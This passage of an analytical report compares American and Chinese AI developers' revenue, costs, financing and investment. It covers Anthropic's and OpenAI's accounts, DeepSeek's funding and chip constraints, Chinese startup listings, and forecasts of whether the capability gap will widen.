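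OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The gap between the countries is probably larger, because this total leaves out Google and every other American developer.

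OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's growth may have paused since then. Fortune reported in December that the $50 billion rate had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

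Chinese models are heavily used despite the revenue gap. ByteDance's Doubao was processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). But most users pay little or nothing. Goldman Sachs notes that the top Chinese chatbots are all free and that Chinese businesses and consumers rarely pay for software. So part of the gap is unrelated to model quality.

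The American lead probably matters more to some customers than others. A company that gives models programming jobs lasting a day or more has good reason to pay for the newest model, since a three-month lag nearly halves the length of task a model can complete.

More chips also let a developer serve more customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought extra computing power under short-term contracts at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year deals, presumably because its long-term capacity was not enough.

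### What the revenue costs

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed the short-term computing contracts. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor guide to the cost of building and running models.

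OpenAI is much further from breaking even. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. It spent about $21 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Between the two quarters, revenue grew by a little over $3 billion and costs by about $4 billion, so growth alone wasn't bringing OpenAI closer to a profit.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and more than six times what Rhodium expects leading Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Because the payments are spread over many years, Anthropic can afford them if its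 revenue keeps growing quickly, but slower growth would make the commitments very dangerous.

For now, Anthropic has no trouble finding money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, raising $93.5 billion before fees. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* gives a record $81.3 billion, which apparently leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

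Stanford HAI's measure of private investment excludes public offerings, so none of this money will count toward the US total for 2026. The 23-to-1 ratio could therefore fall in the next edition of the Index even if American developers can raise more money.

### Why money raised in 2025 shows up late

Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in the 2.7% comparison, came out in February 2026. The first phase of training a leading model can take more than 100 days. If the later phase and testing took another two months, Anthropic must have started by about the end of August 2025, before it raised its $13 billion round in September. That money could have helped pay for the end of the process, but not the start. If Anthropic built the model on an earlier one, the first phase was already over before the round.

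The delay is longer when a company builds its own data center. Before training can start, the company has to find a site with enough electricity, put up the building, and install and connect the chips, which commonly takes a year or more. Money raised in early 2025 for a new data center might therefore contribute to a model released in late 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic's accounts show that cash doesn't remove this delay. The company was still paying extra for short-term computing contracts while holding more than $140 billion in available funds, and it expects to replace those contracts only as long-term capacity comes online.

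If money takes about a year to affect a model, the 12-to-1 investment ratio for 2024 fits the March 2026 scores better than the 23-to-1 ratio for 2025. But the delay is a weaker explanation for the scores at the end of 2026. By then, companies had had a year or more to spend their 2025 money on rented chips, and the lag between public models had shrunk to about three months. Some of the extra computing went to serving customers, and some probably went to unreleased models. The data centers still under construction won't have a measurable effect until 2027 or later.

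### How Chinese companies pay for their build-out

Rhodium expects $139 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in China in 2026. The $10.7 billion of revenue from AI models would cover 7.7% of that, which is where the widely reported figure of "less than 8%" comes from.

By the same calculation, revenue covers a larger share of investment in the US, but still a small one. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts American data center investment at around $800 billion in 2026, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would cover 13.5% of it. The calculation understates the return on investment in both countries, because chips and buildings last for several years and also earn money from cloud customers and advertising.

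| Measure | US | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from AI models, annual rate | $108 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $10.7 billion |
| Expected investment in AI infrastructure, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion |
| Revenue as a share of that investment | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| Free cash flow of large technology companies, 2025 | $191 billion (five companies) | about $25 billion (three companies) |
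| The same, first half of 2026 | $14 billion | about −$2 billion |

*Free cash flow* is the cash a company has left from its business after paying for capital expenditure. For Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, it fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. About 51 billion yuan of the decline came from Tencent's advance payments for AI in the second quarter. Without those payments, the total would have been positive. They are still real spending and add to the financial strain, even if their timing made one half-year look worse.

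Rhodium's spending estimate appears to include ByteDance. The company isn't one of the 13 in the survey, but Rhodium names ByteDance's expanded spending plan as the biggest contributor to this year's increase. The cash flow figures don't cover ByteDance, which made the best Chinese model in the Index, so its finances may be healthier than those of its rivals.

American companies' free cash flow fell similarly, and they made up for it by borrowing. The five in the table raised $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, mainly by selling long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and share sales and have not yet raised money in the bond market. They may still be able to do so, though Caixin reports that Moody's considers their finances less flexible than those of their American rivals.

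Their ordinary businesses are under pressure too. Lee reports in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Alibaba's net profit fell 75% in the quarter to June while its capital spending rose 75%, and that it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for AI. Alibaba's shopping sites and Tencent's advertising depend on Chinese consumers, who have been spending less.

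Selling shares raises more money when prices are high. The STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology market, fell 43% between late July and November 2026. The fall matters most to developers that plan to list on that market, and less to Alibaba and Tencent, which trade in Hong Kong.

### What DeepSeek's founder said it cannot afford

The most striking evidence of a shortage is what DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors, according to a leaked transcript quoted by the Times: "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models available right now." DeepSeek didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

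DeepSeek's second funding round brought in about $15 billion and took its total above $20 billion. Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) mentions a supposed transcript of a closed meeting with investors that circulated in July. If the Times used the same transcript, Liang was speaking before that round.

A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would cost very roughly $225 million at US prices. DeepSeek could afford many such runs, so Liang was probably talking about still larger models, or about the total cost of experiments, training and serving users.

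The price of chips in China also makes a big difference, so what looks like a shortage of money is partly a shortage of chips. Sellers on Goofish, a second-hand marketplace, have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price. At $3 million each, $15 billion would buy 5,000 servers, compared with about 40,000 at the American price. However, an asking price on a resale site is a poor guide to what large buyers pay. DeepSeek can also use Huawei's chips instead, but Liang said it takes four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300.

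### The rise in Chinese fundraising

Lee reports that investors put over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) into Chinese AI startups in the first three months of 2026, 185% more than a year earlier. That is more than the $12.4 billion Quid counted for all of 2025, although the two sources may not cover the same deals.

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised about $172 billion in the same quarter, out of $255.5 billion in AI venture funding worldwide, according to PitchBook data that Lee cites. The three raised nearly 11 times as much as all Chinese AI startups. If all the remaining funding outside China had gone to American companies, the ratio would have been about 15 to 1. If the sources are comparable, the American advantage was therefore smaller than the 23-to-1 ratio of 2025, even though American funding rounds that quarter were very large.

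Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their accounts, summarized by Fortune (2026), show that both businesses are still at an early stage. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and lost $680 million, about $6.50 for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and an adjusted loss of $250 million, about $3.20 per dollar. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.09 per dollar. The three companies define losses differently, so only the large differences mean much.

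Investors bought the shares anyway, and by April Z.ai's had risen more than 570% from the offering price. In May, Caixin reported that the two companies were trading at more than 100 times their annual recurring revenue, compared with 20 to 30 times for Anthropic. At those prices, a Chinese developer could raise much more money per dollar of revenue than an American one. But such valuations can fall quickly, and a company that has to sell shares every year to cover its losses would then be in trouble.

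*China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, which had long avoided outside investors, raised $7.4 billion in 2026 in its first large round. The second round closed in November with 31 investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of about 75% of the shares by having the new investors buy in through a partnership that his company manages. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Huxiu questions why DeepSeek would hurry to go public so soon after raising so much, and finds no sign that it needs the money to continue its research.

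Some of the new money comes from the state. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom took part in DeepSeek's second round. China also set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) national AI fund in January 2025 and, less than a year later, a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund for AI and other priority industries. But Rhodium expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than companies that develop leading models.

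State money also comes with conditions that don't suit long research projects. Leia Wang writes in ChinaTalk that national funds pass money through regional funds and private managers who want results within three to five years. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Such terms discourage founders from risking everything on a model that might fail.

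State support also does not guarantee useful computing power. Wang reports that many Chinese data centers have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

### Whether cheap Chinese models reduce American returns

American investors will earn a return only if customers keep paying for American models. Chinese open-weight models threaten those sales because a customer can download one and run it for little more than the cost of computing.

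American companies are already using Chinese models. *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) attributed the trend to the rising cost of American models. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder later called it "a miss" not to have disclosed this at the start. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for the first time. A month later, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

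In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as users, and say that Chinese models attract companies because they are cheap, easy to customize and good. They consider the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models.

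So far, the effect on American revenue seems small. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its total revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. Competition from American rivals could also have caused some of those cuts. Downloads and tokens are a poor measure of lost sales, because many people who use a free model would never have paid for an expensive one.

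Open weights also make it hard for Chinese developers to earn anything. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash in August, it halved its prices for two weeks. By November, about 20 other companies were selling access to the model for less than Z.ai charged. When an American company runs a Chinese model in an American data center, the cloud provider and Nvidia get paid, but the developer may get nothing. Publishing weights can therefore reduce American developers' profits without solving China's financing problem.

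### Forecasts of whether the gap will widen

Logan Wright, who wrote Rhodium's report with Endeavour Tian, told the Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip restrictions in the long run. China's weak revenue and negative cash flow support this view, but they don't yet show that money is the tighter limit. According to the report, Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips, then rose sharply in 2026 as more Chinese-made chips became available and Nvidia's H200s became easier to buy. If buyers are willing to consider paying eight times the American price for a server, that also suggests some Chinese companies have more money than chips to spend it on.

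Wright could still prove correct about later years. If chips become plentiful, companies will need far more money to buy them. Financing will matter less if the new American rule on renting chips abroad makes them scarcer, because there will be less to buy. Alibaba and Tencent have warned that the rule will slow their growth in AI.

Wang disagrees with Wright and argues that the supply of money isn't what limits Chinese AI companies. Wang compares AI to electric cars. China had about 500 electric car ventures by 2019, and roughly 400 of them closed after the government began to withdraw subsidies, but price wars had made the survivors very competitive abroad. If AI follows the same course, many developers could fail while China's best models keep improving. The comparison is imperfect because a car company earns money from each car it exports, while an open-weight developer often earns nothing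 from a download.

UBS analyst Xiong Wei was more optimistic about China in December 2025, Liu reported, and thought an AI bubble unlikely there because Chinese companies were spending more cautiously. Capital expenditure took up 50% of operating cash flow at China's big cloud companies, compared with 71% at American ones. That safety margin had disappeared by the first half of 2026, when Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan on capital expenditure. Their free cash flow was minus 16 billion yuan, which implies that capital expenditure was about 108% of their operating cash flow.

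UBS still has a point that a collapse in demand would cost Chinese companies less in total than American ones, because they have invested much less and haven't borrowed heavily in the bond market. Lee warns that the American advantage could turn into debt, falling asset values and idle data centers if revenue disappoints.

Lee also thinks the US could regain a wider lead by outspending China by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the size of the lead should depend mainly on the ratio between the two countries' computing power, and forecasters don't expect the spending ratio to change much. Figures from Moody's imply that American companies will spend 6 to 7 times as much as Chinese ones in 2027. Rhodium forecasts higher Chinese spending that year, $193 billion, which would lower the ratio to about 5 if American spending reached the $1 trillion that Moody's considers possible.

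Each doubling of the compute ratio adds only about two and a half months to the expected lead, according to the conversion from Ho and colleagues' data. A modest change in China's financing would therefore be hard to see in the measured lag. But the conversion assumes that both countries have the same methods, so the lag could change much more if Chinese developers ran out of money for experiments while American companies kept their best methods and models to themselves.

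Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests that tight budgets could also lead Chinese developers to put more effort into goals other than building the most capable model. They could then fall further behind on the hardest tests while gaining users with models that are good enough and much cheaper.
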